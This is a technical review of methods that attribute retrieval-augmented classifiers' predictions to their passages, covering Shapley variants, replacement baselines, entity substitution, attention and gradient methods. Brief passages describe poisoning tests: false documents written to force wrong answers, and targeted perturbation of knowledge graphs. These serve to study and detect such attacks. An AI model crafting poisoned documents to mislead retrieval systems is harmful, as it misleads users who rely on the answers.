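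On MuSiQue, a dataset of two-step questions, the sources that MaxShapley ranked highest matched the annotators' choices with a Jaccard index (the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union) of 0.88. MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens that the exact calculation needed, and KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality. MaxShapley's rank correlation with the exact values was above 0.5 on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, but lower on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley agreed with the annotators better than the exact values did, which Patel and colleagues attribute to the unstable grading.

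MaxShapley needs less computation because it measures how well each passage supports the answer instead of how much the passage influenced the model. A passage that agrees with the answer gets credit even if the model never used it, and a passage the model misread gets none even if it changed the answer. The method also misses joint effects, because it scores a group of passages on each point by the highest rating any one of them gets. If D and E each get a rating of zero on the point that the bridge opened in 1934, the pair also gets zero, although together they establish it.

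*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the language model with a simpler model whose exact Shapley values take little computation. For every token in the context, it stores an embedding of the words before it. To explain a token in the response, it finds the stored entries whose preceding words are most similar and predicts the token by a vote among them. A context token gets credit when adding it makes the prediction correct.

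On QuoteSum, where annotators had marked the source passage of each key phrase, TokenShapley found the right passage for 92.5% of Llama 3's examples, compared with 83.9% for matching tokens by the similarity of the model's internal representations. But on news summaries, deleting the sentences TokenShapley chose lowered the log-probability of Llama's summary by 1.01, compared with 1.38 for the sentences ContextCite chose using 64 samples. Xiao and colleagues point out that ContextCite directly optimises this measure, but the measure is more relevant to influence than the QuoteSum one. The result suggests that finding where a phrase came from differs from finding what the model depended on. TokenShapley's Shapley values are exact only for the voting model.

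### The Influence Score

Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, score a document by comparing the model's uncertainty when it sees all the documents with its uncertainty when it sees only that one:

$$\text{IS}_i = H(Y \mid X_1, \dots, X_k) - H(Y \mid X_i).$$

Here $H$ is semantic entropy, which is low when the model's answers to repeated requests agree in meaning. The formula comes from partial information decomposition, a theory of how several sources share information about one outcome.

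The Influence Score was tested on 3,000 wrong answers, collected by replacing one of the five documents for each question with a false one written to produce a wrong answer. The false document had the highest score in 86% of cases, compared with 20% for a random guess. Asking the model to name its main source did nearly as well, with the Influence Score ahead by 1 to 7 percentage points across nine combinations of model and dataset. The reported figures contain at least one error, because in one combination the false document ranked first in 87% of cases but in the top two in only 85%.

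In a second test, the model answered once using the two highest-scoring documents and once using the other three. GPT-4 judged the answer based on the top two closer to the original in 88% to 97% of cases. Sixteen people who compared answers to 20 questions mostly agreed, except where the model could answer from memory, which is a problem for every method in this section.

The first term in the formula is the same for every document, so the ranking depends only on how certain each document makes the model on its own. If a false document makes the model less certain when all the documents are present, every document's score rises equally. This can't affect the ranking, although Gerami and colleagues argue that it helps the false document stand out. The score probably works in this test because the attacker wrote a document that pushes the model firmly towards one answer.

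It also doesn't account for which answer the document favours. Suppose the bridge example included a fourth passage that, alone, made the classifier 95% sure of "supported", but A and B outweighed it and the final probability of "refuted" was still 0.80. Using the entropy of the two labels' probabilities, that passage would score +0.44 bits, while A and B would score 0. It would appear to be the most influential passage even though it favoured the opposite label.

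### From generated text to a class label

Most of these methods explain generated text, but their ideas suit classifiers at least as well. Randl and colleagues note that researchers developed Shapley-based explanations for models that return one output per input. To apply them to generated text, researchers have to hold the original response fixed and measure how likely the model would have been to write it from fewer documents. This step is unnecessary for a classifier with fixed labels.

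| Method | What it was built to score | Use with a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, Shapley values | Any numerical output | Use the label's probability, log-odds or margin |
| ContextCite | Probability of a response | Replace it with the label's probability |
| AttriBoT | Log-probability of a response | Replace it with the label's; the smaller model must know the same task |
| Sketching | Any numerical output | Use the label's margin; requires access to the weights |
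| MaxShapley | Support for points in a written answer | Shows support for the verdict, not influence on it |
| TokenShapley | One token of a response | Exact if the classifier itself votes among labelled neighbours |
| Influence Score | Uncertainty about a written answer | Use the entropy of the label probabilities; ignores direction |

Some of these computational shortcuts don't work for every classifier. AttriBoT's caching requires a model that processes text from left to right, so it doesn't work for encoders such as BERT, where each word's representation also depends on the words after it. TokenShapley's exact calculation would suit a classifier that retrieves labelled examples and takes a vote among their labels, but not BiMind, which averages its neighbours' embeddings and doesn't use their labels. However, BiMind retrieves only three neighbours, so a researcher could run its knowledge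 head on every combination of them and compute exact Shapley values. The empty combination has no average embedding, so it would need a baseline.

If a commercial model returns only a written verdict, $v(S)$ can be 1 when the verdict matches the one given with all the passages and 0 otherwise. In the bridge example, A and B would then each get a Shapley value of 0.5, and C would get 0.

### Sets that no retriever would return

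Shapley values rely on combinations of passages that the classifier would never receive in practice. In the bridge example, all the credit for A and B comes from adding one of them to the empty set or to the set containing only C. But a retriever that found C, which mentions only the bridge's length, would almost certainly also have found the passages about its opening. If the classifier always received three passages in training, its output for one or none may be erratic, and the Shapley values include those outputs in their average. Randl and colleagues have a related concern, and leave out one step of KernelSHAP because it assumes that the documents are independent, while retrieved documents often overlap.

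The reply is that duplicates can't receive credit unless the score considers unrealistic sets. Adding A changes nothing when B is present, so a score based only on realistic sets would give the duplicates zero credit, as leave-one-out does. The total shift of 0.50 also depends on an unrealistic input, because it uses the classifier's output with no passages. The Shapley value further assumes that the sets in between are also informative.

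A compromise is to use only the sets the retriever would return if it stopped earlier: its first passage, its first two and so on. These sets are realistic, and the scores still add up to the total. But if the retriever ranked A just above B, A would get the full 0.50 and B nothing, and a tiny change in the ranking would reverse this. The scores are useful to a developer deciding how many passages to retrieve. An even split seems fairer for a reader who wants to know which passages the verdict rested on, provided the developer has checked that the classifier behaves sensibly with fewer passages than usual.

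None of these scores shows what would happen if A were missing from the document store, because the retriever would replace A with its next-best passage, which might repeat the 1934 date or contradict it. Measuring that effect requires deleting A from the store and rerunning the whole system, including the search.

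## Replacing the knowledge instead of removing it

Deleting passages removes their facts, but it also shortens the input, may leave the evidence field in a state that never occurred in training, and can make the prompt's instructions meaningless. Any of these effects could be the reason a prediction changes. Replacing the content avoids most of the unwanted effects because the amount of text stays the same, much as a drug trial compares the drug with a placebo instead of with no pill.

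### Content and presence effects

In the bridge example, the three passages raised the probability of "refuted" from 0.30 to 0.80. Suppose a developer swaps them for three passages of the same length about unrelated subjects, and the classifier gives "refuted" a probability of 0.55. Half of the 0.50 increase then came from having any text in the evidence field. This could happen if refuted claims in the training data usually had more evidence than supported ones, so that a full field became a cue for "refuted".

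Let $k$ be the retrieved knowledge, $u$ unrelated text of the same length and format, and $\varnothing$ the empty field. The shift in the probability of label $y$ on input $x$ is the sum of two effects:

$$\underbrace{p(y \mid x, k) - p(y \mid x, u)}_{\text{content effect}} + \underbrace{p(y \mid x, u) - p(y \mid x, \varnothing)}_{\text{presence effect}}$$

The content effect and the presence effect are both 0.25 here, but they are equal only on the probability scale. In log-odds they are 1.19 and 1.05, and in bits they are 0.54 and 0.87. A single unrelated text may happen to push the classifier towards a label, so it is safer to average over several.

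*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested all three conditions on six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models answered 125 questions using 50 facts per question from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. One prompt allowed them to add their own knowledge, and another told them to use only the provided facts. The scores are F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

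| Facts in the prompt | Own knowledge allowed | Provided facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| Unrelated | 0.231 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.299 | 0.035 |

When the models could use their own knowledge, the content effect was 0.396 and the presence effect was −0.068. The unrelated facts slightly suppressed answers the models could have given from memory, although two of the six models showed no suppression. Canedo warns against comparing the two scores in the top row because the prompts asked for different answer formats and the scoring was sensitive to format.

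Replacement can also show which part of the knowledge matters. Canedo kept the facts that led to the answer and replaced the others with facts about unrelated entities, so that every prompt still contained 50 facts. F1 changed by only 0.003, so almost all of the content effect came from the facts that led to the answer.

### When the split misleads

The split fails if the instruction changes between runs. In an early experiment, Canedo told the models to use only the provided facts in runs with the graph, but didn't give this instruction in runs without it. The graph then appeared to make answers worse on questions that needed three or four steps. Canedo retracted this finding. With the same instruction in both runs, the graph helped on questions that needed one to three steps, and the result for four steps was inconclusive.

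Keeping the instruction the same doesn't fully solve the problem, because an instruction to use only the evidence makes little sense when there is none. With no facts supplied, that instruction cut the score from 0.299 to 0.035. A developer who measured the graph's contribution against 0.035 would mostly be measuring how closely the models follow the instruction.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports a more extreme case from a small study of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 distinct questions. The model answered 77.6% correctly with retrieved passages, 83.7% with no passages and none with unrelated passages. The presence effect (unrelated passages minus no passages) is therefore −83.7 points and the content effect (retrieved minus unrelated passages) is +77.6, although retrieval lowered accuracy by only about 6 points. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages and otherwise reply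 "Not enough information", which it did every time the passages were unrelated. The run with no passages needed a different instruction.

A fact-checker with a "not enough information" label could behave this way without any such instruction, because that label is correct when the passages are unrelated to the claim. The classifier has to process the content of the passages to choose that label, yet the split would count the shift as a presence effect. The problem is smaller for a classifier that must choose between "supported" and "refuted", like the one in the bridge example.

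The choice of unrelated text also matters. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) varied the number of documents in a prompt while keeping its total length fixed. When the extra documents were random Wikipedia paragraphs instead of irrelevant passages returned by a search, the larger models' performance improved as the number of documents grew. This suggests that irrelevant search results confuse models more than random text does. Random text can still do harm, however. In *URAG* (2026), adding ten random documents to the ten retrieved ones greatly reduced the accuracy and certainty of most systems on two datasets, including the fact-checking dataset DialFact. It had no effect on ODEX, a set of programming tasks that the underlying models already handled well.

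Some researchers use more than one replacement. *RAVENEA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about culture in images, includes one control with random strings of characters and another with Wikipedia articles about countries outside the benchmark. Models did better with the documents chosen by the benchmark's own retriever than with either control. The possible baselines differ in how many properties of the real passages they preserve:

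| Baseline | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | The input being classified | Length, format, language, topic and facts |
| Random characters | Length and format | Language, topic and facts |
| Passages about something else | Length, format and language | Topic and facts |
| Passages on the same topic that don't settle the claim | Length, format, language and topic | The relevant facts |
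| The same passages with one fact altered | Nearly everything | One fact |

The content effect includes less with each baseline further down the table. It includes the benefit of having readable text when the baseline is random characters, but only the effect of a single fact when the baseline is the same text with that fact altered.

### Changing every edge of a knowledge graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested whether models that use a knowledge graph depend on its facts. They trained each model with the real graph, froze its weights and then altered every edge (a link such as "child – at location – classroom") by swapping relations between edges, replacing each relation with an implausible one, or rewiring edges to different concepts. In another test, they deleted all but ten of the graph's edges.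 They also used reinforcement learning to find replacement relations that kept performance high while making the graph's meaning as different as possible from the original.

The table shows accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions for two BERT-based models, Relation Network (RN) and MHGRN.

| Graph used in testing | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
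|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real graph | 56.87% | 57.21% | 66.80% | 68.00% |
| Relations chosen by reinforcement learning | 55.21% | 55.52% | 67.30% | 67.70% |
| Relations swapped | 53.42% | 53.42% | 67.00% | 67.30% |
| Edges rewired | 53.42% | 52.22% | 66.60% | 67.00% |
| Edges deleted | 52.21% | 51.00% | 66.80% | 67.60% |
| Separate model with no graph | 53.41% | 53.41% | 62.00% | 62.00% |

On CommonsenseQA, the relations chosen by reinforcement learning preserved slightly more than half of the gain from the graph, while the simpler changes eliminated it. Deletion reduced accuracy below that of the model trained without a graph. RN scored 4.7 points higher with the real graph than after deletion, but only 3.5 points higher than the model trained without a graph, so the comparison with deletion overstates the graph's contribution.

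That 1.2-point difference could be training noise, since the accuracy of SalKG's text-only BERT model varied by more than that between seeds. The recommendation models that Raman and colleagues tested provide stronger evidence. They used AUC, the chance that a model ranks an item the user chose above one the user didn't choose, so random guessing would score 50%. On Last.FM, a music dataset, RippleNet scored 56.23% with its graph and 45.98% after the edges were deleted, while a model without a graph scored 50.75%. Deleting the edges therefore did harm beyond the loss of their information.

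The opposite problem appears on OpenBookQA, where none of the changes, even deleting nearly every edge, had much effect on accuracy. Both models still stayed well ahead of the one without a graph. The facts available during testing can't explain most of this advantage, which probably came from training with the graph or from the extra parameters used to process it. Someone comparing two separately trained models, as in SalKG, would have attributed the advantage to the knowledge.

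Raman and colleagues conclude that these models don't use the graph as a person would. The reinforcement learning result gives this only limited support, because the procedure searched for changes that would largely preserve the model's performance. It shows that a graph can lose much of its meaning for people and still be useful to a model, but it doesn't show that false facts are generally harmless.

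### Random facts in place of relevant ones

In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied five systems that add facts to BERT-style models, mostly as embeddings. They replaced the facts about the entities in each text with randomly chosen facts, and in some experiments with random numbers. On Open Entity, where the task is to identify the type of an entity in a sentence, ERNIE, one of the five systems, reached an F1 of 75.33 with relevant facts, 75.37 with random facts and 75.07 with random numbers. The published figure for BERT without added facts was 73.56.

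Taken at face value, these figures give a content effect of almost zero and a presence effect of about 1.8 points. Fu and colleagues hypothesize that any added material may act as data augmentation, which reduces overfitting by varying the training inputs. Their main evidence is the similar gaps between training and validation loss.

But the experiment used the random facts in training as well as testing, so a model could learn to ignore them. The results show that ERNIE learned the task about equally well with either kind of fact, but not whether a model trained with relevant facts uses them on a particular input.

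Fu and colleagues took a trained ERNIE model and ran it twice on each test sentence, once with relevant facts and once with random ones. On TACRED, where the model identifies the relation between two entities, more than 99.6% of the predicted labels were the same in both runs, although the probabilities may still have changed. The facts may not have been helping on this dataset, because ERNIE's average F1 in their main experiment was 63.79, below the 66.00 published for BERT alone. The result is weak evidence about systems whose accuracy clearly improves with retrieval.

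On FewRel, another relation dataset, the relevant facts did matter. ERNIE scored 87.87 with them and 85.62 with random ones. Fu and colleagues distrust this result because the dataset's labels match relations in Wikidata, which also supplied the entity embeddings, so the embeddings may reveal the answer. Such a leak would be a good reason not to credit the injection method with the gain. But a contribution score should still count the gain as a content effect, because the content of the knowledge changed the predictions.

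Newer results suggest the finding depends on how knowledge enters the model. Canedo's models receive facts as text, and replacing the correct facts with unrelated ones removed most of their score. Even in the 2023 study, the gap between relevant and random facts on FewRel grew to 3.91 points when Fu and colleagues wrote short conceptual facts, such as "Grumpy Cat cat animal", into the text. BiMind adds knowledge as embeddings, as ERNIE does, and its accuracy on ReCOVery barely changed when Zhang and colleagues swapped its knowledge base. These systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

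### Swapping entities to see whether the answer follows

Altering a passage can reverse the relevant information, whereas substituting unrelated text removes it. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another entity. In one altered passage about the First World War, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. When asked whom the United States had fought, the model still answered "Germany".

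They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share of altered passages for which it still gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share for which it gives the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

A T5 model trained on Natural Questions had a ratio of 29.5% on questions from its own training set. It rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, partly because it often gave a third answer. Larger models relied more on memory. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from below 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

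Longpre and colleagues also included a control that replaced a name with another name for the same entity, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". The model still switched to a third answer at least 15% of the time. Some of these answers were only different wordings of the original, which the strict scoring counted as changes, but others were real errors. An edit can therefore change a prediction even when it leaves the facts unchanged.

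To test the bridge classifier this way, a developer would change 1934 to 1931 in passages A and B, because changing only A would make the passages contradict each other. The altered passages support the claim, so a classifier that relies on its evidence should give "refuted" a much lower probability. As a control, the developer would change 1934 to 1935, which still contradicts the claim. If both edits lower the probability by the same amount, the classifier is reacting to the editing or to the unfamiliar date, not to whether the evidence supports the claim.

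The developer also has to check and record whether each edit changed the passage, because a failed edit can otherwise be mistaken for evidence that the model didn't use the passage. Fasolino used automatic rules to try to corrupt all three passages for a question. The rule for changing numbers altered all three in only 6% of cases, because most passages contained no number that it could change. The rule for inserting negations altered all three in 37%.

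Entity substitution is still in use. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used it to create misleading passages, and separately tested irrelevant passages by sampling them at random. But swapping a name tests only a small part of the information a model might use from a passage. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered passages so that they no longer supported the answer. Despite the change in meaning, the models mostly still answered with an entity named in the passages. A model can therefore adopt a swapped name without using the passage's argument, which seriously limits entity substitution as a way to test fact-checkers.

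The 2021 finding that models often keep giving memorized answers doesn't hold for every newer model. In Fasolino's study, Llama 3.1 never answered from memory when its passages were unrelated, and Canedo's six models almost never did under the strict prompt. Those models were given explicit instructions that the 2021 model didn't have. How much a model relies on its passages evidently depends on the prompt as well as on its training.

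### Inputs unlike those in training

Deletion can mislead even when the researcher has matched the instructions. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. A researcher scores each word by replacing it with the placeholder that BERT uses for hidden words. The placeholder never appeared in the sentiment training, so the model's output for it depends largely on the model's random starting weights and on design choices. This arbitrary output affects every word's score.

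Hase and colleagues accept that the removal caused the change in that model's prediction. They object that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from data, when it also reflects factors such as the random seed. The same problem arises when a fact-checker that always had passages in training is given an empty evidence field.

They removed the same words in five ways to measure how much the removal method matters when the lost information is identical. On a sentiment dataset, replacing word embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the placeholder did. For models without special training, they recommend using the placeholder or blocking the model's attention to the removed words.

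Their main remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs. They added a copy of every training example with 50% to 95% of its words removed and the label unchanged. This raised accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. It lowered accuracy on complete inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The equivalent for a knowledge-augmented classifier is to drop the retrieved knowledge from a random share of training inputs, which a user of a commercial model can't do.

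On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, Hase and colleagues kept the claim intact and removed the evidence words that mattered most to the prediction. The model's confidence dropped by 37.72 points after ordinary training and by 24.07 after training with incomplete inputs. They interpret differences like this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs inflate the drop. Alternatively, the new training may have changed what the model relied on. It rewarded the model for predicting the label with most of the evidence missing, so the model may have learned to use the claim more. The smaller drop would then be accurate for the new model but wouldn't show that the original drop was too large.

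Replacement has a similar weakness, because false text can also be unlike anything in the model's training data. When Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another entity of the same type, human annotators judged 84% of the results grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages. When the new entity had a different type, such as an organisation in place of a person, they judged 16% grammatical. Implausible edits can also make a model appear not to use its evidence. When the researchers replaced a number or date with a name, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data.

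Training a model on altered passages makes it more familiar with them, but it also changes the model. When Longpre and colleagues added such passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer, the memorisation ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. This teaches a model to follow its passages, whereas training with missing knowledge and unchanged labels teaches it to manage without them. Preparing a classifier for one of these tests may therefore change the reliance on knowledge that the test is meant to measure.

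Real passages that disagree avoid some of the artificiality. *Who's Who* (2024) builds conflicts from Wikipedia articles about different people or things that share a name. For the bridge claim, a developer could use an article about another bridge with the same name but a different opening date. The text would be fluent and accurate about that other bridge. But it would differ from the original passages in many details besides the date, so a change in the prediction would be harder to attribute to the date.

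## Reading attention weights, gates and internal activations

Deleting or replacing passages shows how a classifier behaves on an input it didn't receive. A researcher with access to the model's weights can instead examine the calculation that produced the real prediction. In the bridge example, leave-one-out gives both duplicates a score of zero, but internal values from the original run might show that the classifier took the date from passage A and hardly used B. They might also show parts of the route from passage to label that comparing outputs alone can't reveal, such as which layers carried the date forward.

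### Heat maps over retrieved facts

Attention weights are the easiest internal values to display. An attention layer gives each of several vectors a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and outputs the weighted average. If the vectors represent retrieved facts, the weights seem to show how much each fact affected the classifier's decision.

Gajbhiye, Al Moubayed and Bradley (2021), in *ExBERT*, presented attention weights in this way. ExBERT is a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. If the first sentence says that a wave is about to hit four boys and the second that it is about to crash on them, ExBERT can use ConceptNet facts linking "wave" with "crash" and "crash" with "hit". It turns each fact into a short sentence and encodes it separately as one vector. For every token in the original pair of sentences, it then calculates

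$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{H^q (E^k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) E^v,$$

where $H^q$ comes from the tokens, $E^k$ and $E^v$ are two transformations of the fact vectors, and $d$ is the number of coordinates in each transformed vector. The softmax produces the attention weights. Twelve attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own transformations, and Gajbhiye and colleagues averaged the twelve sets of weights to draw a heat map. In one example, the tokens "speaking" and "talking" gave most of their weight to the fact "speaking is talking". The researchers conclude that ExBERT uses the retrieved facts effectively.

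The heat maps are weak evidence for this. ExBERT retrieves facts because they resemble the input, so tokens would probably match facts containing the same words even if the facts had no effect on the label. The weights also add up to one even when every fact is useless, so they can show how attention is split among the facts, but not how much the facts mattered in total. Even that split can mislead, because a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds more to the average than a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 1.

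Gajbhiye and colleagues varied the number of facts, but they didn't delete the highlighted ones to see whether the label changed. On SNLI, accuracy peaked at 91.5% with 11 facts and fell when they added more. This shows that the amount of knowledge affected average accuracy, but not that the highlighted facts affected individual predictions.

### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions. Their main models used a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions, so each word's vector also contains information about its neighbours. An attention layer then averaged these vectors. The tasks included text classification, question answering and SNLI, but none involved retrieval.

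They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, leave-one-out and the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in the word's representation. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On one set of newsgroup posts, both figures were close to 0.1. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the BiLSTM weakens the correlation because a high weight at one word's position may reflect information from other words.

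Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In a review that called a film a waste of time, the model gave high attention to "waste". Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. A targeted search found weights that moved the attention to "was" and left the prediction essentially the same. They argue that if two very different sets of weights give the same prediction, neither can be the reason for it. There were exceptions. When a model predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention usually changed the prediction, perhaps because only a few words in the notes indicated the diagnosis.

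Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. A trained part of the model computes the attention weights, so the model may never produce the ones a researcher inserts. They also objected that the search was too loosely constrained, because an average IMDB review contains 179 tokens and many weightings of 179 vectors give the same single probability. Finally, they argued that an explanation can be informative without being the only possible one.

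They limited their own experiments to classifiers with two labels. When they forced a model to weight every word equally, its F1 on a set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing attention weights can't reveal much about a model that barely depends on them, so they dropped this dataset and the newsgroup posts. They then gave fixed attention weights from different sources to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this model too. The table shows the simpler model's F1.

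| Source of the weights | IMDB | SST (film review sentences) | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| BiLSTM trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, so they contain information about which words are useful. The last row comes from models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to reproduce the original predictions with attention as different as possible. These models avoid the pair's objection to inserted weights because they compute their attention in the normal way. On IMDB, one model had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by 0.022 on average. Yet the Jensen–Shannon divergence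 between the two models' attention, a measure of how much two distributions differ, was 0.615 out of a possible 0.693 on the scale used here. So a model can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention, although the different attention is usually a worse guide to which words are useful.

This result may not apply beyond classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the training did not produce different attention weights.

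The low correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out scores remains the strongest evidence against heat maps, but it doesn't show which measure is wrong. In the bridge example, if a classifier divided its attention equally between A and B, its attention weights would differ from the leave-one-out scores and would arguably be the better guide. Jain and Wallace caution against treating leave-one-out scores or gradients as the truth.

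The meaning of an attention weight also depends on how the model encodes the knowledge. ExBERT encodes each fact separately, so a weight on a fact's vector at least applies to that fact alone. Passages in a language model's prompt interact, so a late layer's attention to passage A may pick up information from passage B.

### Why a gate value is not a contribution

When a classifier has a gate, as BiMind does, a weight of 0.9 on the knowledge doesn't necessarily mean that the knowledge was responsible for 90% of the decision. For example, if the input and the knowledge lead to the same logits, every weight produces the same output.

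Suppose there are two labels, and the correct one has a margin of $m_0$ from the input alone and $m_E$ from the knowledge. If the logits are combined as in BiMind, a weight of $w$ on the knowledge changes the margin from $m_0$ by $w(m_E - m_0)$.

| Margin from the input | Margin from the knowledge | Weight on the knowledge | Final margin | Change due to the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
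| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −8 | 0.3 | −1 | −3 |

A weight of 0.9 had no effect here, while a weight of 0.3 made a correct prediction wrong. A gate's weight is informative only when multiplied by the difference between the two sources, so BiMind's heavy weighting of its knowledge head doesn't show that the neighbours changed its predictions.

That multiplication works only when the model blends logits. ExBERT also has a gate, but its gate blends vectors inside the network. For each token, the model mixes information from the facts and the sentence pair, using two learned weights that add up to one. It then adds the result to the token's representation, combines all the tokens and passes them through further layers, so no simple formula gives the gate's contribution to the label. A researcher could set the weight on the facts to zero and rerun the model, but that brings back the artificial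 input that reading internals was supposed to avoid.

### Combining internal values with output changes

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method for explaining written answers. MIRAGE uses output changes to select which answer tokens to explain, and internal values to identify the passage responsible. For each token in the answer, it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the retrieved documents, then keeps the tokens with unusually large shifts, for example those more than one standard deviation above the answer's average.

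For each of these tokens $y$, MIRAGE finds the token $y'$ that the model would have preferred without the documents. It then scores every context token $c_j$ by the length of a gradient:

$$a_j = \left\| \nabla_{c_j} \big( p(y) - p(y') \big) \right\|.$$

This measures how strongly a tiny change in $c_j$ would affect the model's preference for $y$ over $y'$. MIRAGE cites the documents that contain the highest-scoring tokens.

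On questions in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators on 83.4% of question–document pairs without tuning, and on 86.7% after Qi and colleagues set its threshold using 142 annotated examples. A separate 11-billion-parameter model that checks whether a document supports an answer reached 84.2% with everything translated into English. These figures don't directly test whether a document influenced the model, because the annotators judged only whether it supported the answer.

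In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, while the retrieved document said that the code stops an alarm that has already gone off. MIRAGE cited nothing for this sentence, which Qi and colleagues count as correct because the document doesn't support the statement. But the document may still have caused the error, if the model misread it. Deleting the document and checking whether the model still writes the sentence would help to settle this.

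Applying MIRAGE to a classifier would take little compute, because one label needs only one gradient calculation. But if the passages strengthen a label that the classifier would have chosen without them, $y$ and $y'$ are the same, and the formula as written gives every passage a score of zero. Comparing the label with its strongest rival would avoid this. A gradient's length also has no sign, so a passage that opposed the label could score as high as one that favoured it.

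ARC-JSD applies leave-one-out to sentences instead of using gradients. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, compare the model's predictions with each retrieved sentence ($P$) and without it ($Q$), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

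ARC-JSD adds up the divergences over all the tokens in the answer. On MuSiQue, where the context averages about 94 sentences, it was more accurate than MIRAGE and ContextCite at identifying the sentence that annotators had marked. Its average improvement over the methods tested was about 10.7%.

For a classifier, $P$ and $Q$ would be the label probabilities. In the bridge example, deleting all three passages gives a divergence of 0.19 bits, but deleting any one of them gives zero. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' suggestion to flag an answer as using no evidence when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. They interpret such scores as a sign that the model answered from memory or that the passages were irrelevant, but duplicate passages also produce such low scores, even when the label depends on them.

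### From locating components to changing them

After finding the most influential sentence, ARC-JSD measures how much each attention head and each MLP (the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately) responds to it. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a single component's output to get a distribution over words. ARC-JSD then compares this distribution with and without the sentence. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, the heads that changed most were mainly in the higher layers.

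It is harder to tell whether a component supplied retrieved or stored knowledge. In one example, the retrieved text described mosquitoes as having "a pair of wings", and the model answered that a mosquito has two wings. Deleting that sentence affected the token "two" more than any other. With the sentence present, the probability of "two" rose after the MLPs in two late layers, which Li and colleagues interpret as the MLPs adding stored knowledge. But the probability would also rise if the MLPs were converting "a pair" from the passage into "two".

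A component can also respond to a sentence without affecting the answer, because later layers may not use its output. Li and colleagues therefore changed the components directly. Switching off the ten highest-ranked heads shifted the model's responses by an average divergence of 2.23, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random result had a standard deviation of 0.76, larger than the difference between the averages, so some random sets may have shifted the responses as much as the selected one.

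In another experiment, they selected 200 HotpotQA questions and weakened the outputs of the five highest-ranked heads and MLPs in a 7-billion-parameter model, with the largest reductions for those that pushed the model away from its answer. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contradicted the correct answer even though the retrieved text contained that answer.

| Change to the model | Hallucination rate | Factual F1 |
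|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 76.1 |
| Selected components weakened | 8.2% | 75.9 |
| Random components weakened | 12.7% | 69.4 |

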